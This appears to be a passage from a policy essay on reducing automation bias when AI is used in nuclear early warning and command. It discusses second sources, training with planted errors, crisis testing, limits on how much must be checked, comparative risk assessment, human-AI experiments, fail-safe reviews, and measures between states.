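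In nuclear warning, a leader may rely on a system's average record in the one case where it does not apply. Showing the system's updated confidence helps only if that confidence falls when the input is unfamiliar. The Soviet computer rated the reliability of its false alarm as "highest", so showing Petrov more of the computer's confidence would have made the display more misleading.

### Separate sources of evidence

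Requiring a second source means that no single output is enough for a decision. In the invented crisis example, a second independent alarm raised the chance of an attack from 17% to 80%. Suppose instead that 30% of the first sensor's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as a faulty computer, that always triggers the second sensor as well. The chance of an attack after two alarms is then only about 37%, but an officer who assumes the alarms are independent will still think it is 80%.

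Two language models trained on much the same text and given the same intelligence reports are closer to one source than to two. An analyst who forms an opinion after reading a model's answer isn't an independent source either. To get an independent opinion, an agency would need to give the analyst different data, or at least ask for a written judgement before showing the model's answer.

Requiring two sources to confirm an attack means missing more attacks. If each sensor detects 80% of real attacks and their misses are independent, both will detect the same attack only 64% of the time. A state that fears a disarming strike may therefore be tempted to drop the rule during a crisis, when it is most needed.

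### Practising with failures

Airport security tests screeners' attention with software that inserts fictional images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the threat. Trainers could similarly plant wrong AI assessments among correct ones in nuclear exercises and record how often officers notice. This would give officers experience with system failures, which they rarely get on duty, and show commanders how much their officers depend on the system.

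Testing whether an officer reliably catches errors would take many planted errors. An officer who catches all of 30 has shown, with 95% confidence, only that they miss fewer than about one in ten. Showing that they miss fewer than one in a hundred would require catching about 300 in a row. Trainers could pool results across crews, but that would hide differences between individuals.

Planting errors in a live warning system would be reckless. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario running on NORAD's operational computers displayed a massive Soviet attack, and fighters took off before officers established that the warning was false. Trainers therefore need separate equipment, and crews will usually know that they are in an exercise. People may be more suspicious when they know they are being tested, so exercises will probably overstate how well crews would catch errors in real operations.

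Showing people a system's failures in training can also teach them to trust it too little. In the undergraduate's experiment with fictional Korean crises, participants who had watched the AI make one obvious mistake largely ignored its last assessment. A good programme would include correct warnings that look doubtful as well as wrong ones that look convincing. It would also mark officers down for rejecting warnings too readily or too rarely.

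### Testing for a crisis

Even a perfectly trained officer needs to know how often the system is wrong under the conditions of an actual alarm. To measure this, testers would have to run the system with the rival's missiles dispersed, some sensors jammed and false data in the feeds. They should test the software and its users together, because a tired crew may handle a mediocre output much worse than the engineers who built the system would.

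The Senate committee's draft would help with some of this. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's independent testing office would check that the systems it covers work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That would be valuable for nuclear warning, since NORAD did not record false messages from its own equipment until June 1980. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, so it is unclear who would do the testing.

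The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists automation bias as a hazard alongside software vulnerabilities and invented output. This is useful because engineers can otherwise treat overreliance as the user's problem and leave it out of the tests. Measuring the detection rate would still require simulations, and the more closely these resemble preparation for war, the more they may frighten a rival, as Able Archer did.

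### Leaving time to check

Governments could also limit AI to outputs that people have time to check. Suppose a president has 15 minutes and an AI-written brief contains 40 factual claims, each of which takes an officer 30 seconds to trace to its source. Checking every claim would take 20 minutes. If the brief had only eight claims, checking would take four minutes, leaving 11 for everything else. A limit on length is crude, but it is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on anyone being sceptical.

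People can easily check some AI outputs in the time they have. Planners have months to review options that software drafts in peacetime, and analysts have days to follow up an unusual pattern of submarine movements. An officer can compare a heat signature with earlier launches in seconds if the display puts them side by side. But when a recommendation to strike is based on thousands of reports that nobody in the room has read, the people deciding have nowhere near enough time to check it.

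This rule is a reasonable default because nobody has shown that leaders would do better with output they can't check. However, it takes AI away from leaders in the minutes when they would most like its help, and it could increase the risk if people would do even worse without the software. Agahi warns against failing to verify the intelligence behind AI-generated assessments, and discusses the American strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. Regardless of how much AI contributed to it, the strike shows that acting on unverified intelligence can kill many people even when no missiles are incoming and attackers can choose when to act.

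### Several explanations instead of one

Analysts can also make overreliance harder by changing the form of their conclusions. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed "comparative risk assessment", which weights each explanation by its probability and by the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The board considered three explanations for the Soviet war scare: propaganda, a power struggle and genuine fear. It conceded that analysts in 1984 could reasonably have thought either of the first two the most likely. But its method doesn't need precise probabilities. If wrongly rejecting genuine fear would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting propaganda, genuine fear deserves more attention as long as it is more than one-twentieth as likely. If the probability of propaganda is 60%, the probability of genuine fear only has to be above 3%.

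Analysts who disagreed about whether the chance of genuine fear was 10% or 40% could have given the same advice, such as removing the most alarming parts of the next exercise. This protects against overreliance on software, because an error in a model's estimate often won't change the advice. Readers also have to see the consequences of being wrong before they adopt the most likely explanation.

The board thought that the officers in charge of Able Archer had lacked such guidance, and it recommended a review of how the United States manages military exercises. But it explicitly rejected competing analyses, comparing them to a debating society in which institutional rivals show off their advocacy. An agency that used three AI models to generate arguments for different conclusions would be holding that kind of debate, unless someone then judged all three explanations by the same standard.

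The second weight counts only the harm of wrongly rejecting an explanation, which is a serious weakness. Suppose a warning system raises an alarm that has a 17% chance of being a real attack and an 83% chance of being a sensor fault. If wrongly rejecting the attack would be 100 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting the fault, the attack ranks far higher. A leader who treated this ranking as a reason to launch would start a nuclear war over a false alarm in about five out of six such cases. The threshold formula avoids this because it also includes the harm of acting on a false alarm. The board's method works best for choosing what to investigate and which minor, reversible precautions to take. Even there, officials could inflate the harm assigned to their favourite scenario until it ranked first.

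### Experiments on explanations and forced reflection

Researchers have tested several ways to make people rely less on wrong advice from AI, mostly with doctors or online volunteers. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors to diagnose written cases with a language model's help. The half who received only correct advice scored about 85%, while the half who received advice with deliberate errors in some cases scored about 73%.

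All the doctors had completed training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training evidently didn't protect them fully, but the experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. The experiment resembles a nuclear briefing more closely than most studies do, because professionals were reading a model's prose about an ambiguous case.

Combining people with AI does not guarantee better decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Showing people the AI's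 explanations or confidence made no significant difference overall.

These averages come from studies published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the AI they tested was much weaker than what governments can buy today. The averages also do not show that officers should defer to software whenever it has the better record. In a nuclear crisis, nobody would know whether the officer or the system was the better judge, and that might change from one alarm to the next.

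Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make the AI's answers easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Whether participants checked its answers depended on the effort required and on what they stood to gain. People relied on the AI less when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot. Explanations that were hard to follow helped much less.

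This could explain some of the conflicting results in other studies. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation that an officer cannot check quickly mostly encourages the officer to agree. A link to the radar track behind an alarm will therefore probably help more than a well-written paragraph about why the alarm is credible.

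Forced reflection makes people think before they can agree with an AI's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. In one version they made their own choice before seeing the AI's advice, in another they had to wait for the advice, and in a third they saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong advice less often in these versions than when the AI simply gave its answer with an explanation, but they still followed it too often.

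Participants least liked the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. The participants were choosing ingredients, so the results may not apply to a decision that could start a nuclear war. A warning centre could still require officers to record their own estimate before the software showed its estimate. This would take little time if the estimate were a single number, but officers who found the step annoying might start to enter the same number every time.

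### Fail-safe reviews

Before using any of these measures, a government would need to know where AI influences its nuclear decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to find out through fail-safe reviews, which it defines as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Pentagon commissioned such a review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations.

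AI makes these reviews harder. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaves largely as designed, that people make the important judgements, and that tests can establish whether a technology works. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that all three assumptions may no longer hold. It also points out that frontier AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expert, with clearance to see each other's work.

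Such a team could start from the president's briefing and trace every sentence back to a sensor, a person or a model. The trace would have to cover the conventional intelligence and planning tools that Shanahan worries about, because their output can reach a nuclear briefing unnoticed. Reviewers could also plant errors throughout the chain and see how far each one travels before someone notices.

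A state can carry out a fail-safe review alone, without trusting a rival or revealing anything to it. That is the best argument for these reviews, but secrecy also limits them, because outsiders can't tell whether a review was thorough and the agencies under review control most of the information. Timing is also a problem, since a supplier may update a model many times between reviews. Reviewers could ask for a new test after each major update, but agencies might then put off updates that would fix faults.

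### Measures between states

Rivals cannot tell from a state's internal reviews, however careful, whether its leaders will treat a computer's estimate sceptically. States can use confidence-building measures to reassure each other about their intentions or practices, often without a treaty. The UN General Assembly called for such measures in resolution 80/23 and asked nuclear-weapon states to voluntarily inform relevant forums about their policies, "without prejudice to national security". In June 2026 states met in Geneva for a three-day informal exchange on military AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

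States could go beyond a general promise by publishing which nuclear tasks they keep free of AI, how they test the rest and what they have learned from accidents. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. But a government that describes its warning system in detail also helps an attacker deceive that system. A list of past failures would be especially useful to an adversary trying to cause another.

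Verification is even harder, because satellites that can count missile silos cannot show which model a command centre runs. Even if inspectors examined the software, its owner could replace it the next day. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) concludes that rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the UN resolution can achieve, and these obstacles apply more widely.

Some measures avoid the problem of inspecting software. States can announce missile launches and large exercises in advance, which gives the other side an innocent explanation for an alarming signal and so weakens the loop between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches. A rival can check a launch notice by watching whether the missile flies as announced.

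Advance notices of launches and exercises only work if they reach the people who need them. Norway had told Russia about its scientific rocket before the false alarm of 1995, but the message never reached the radar crews. Software could match notices to radar tracks automatically, which is one of the safer uses of AI in early warning because an officer can check the match by reading the notice in seconds. An attacker could announce an exercise as cover, so a notice should lower the estimated chance of an attack without reducing it to zero.

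Sharing early-warning data directly would give each country another way to check an alarm. In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would exchange this data, but it never opened. Officers there could have asked the other side about its own launches, though they might reasonably have distrusted the answer in a crisis.
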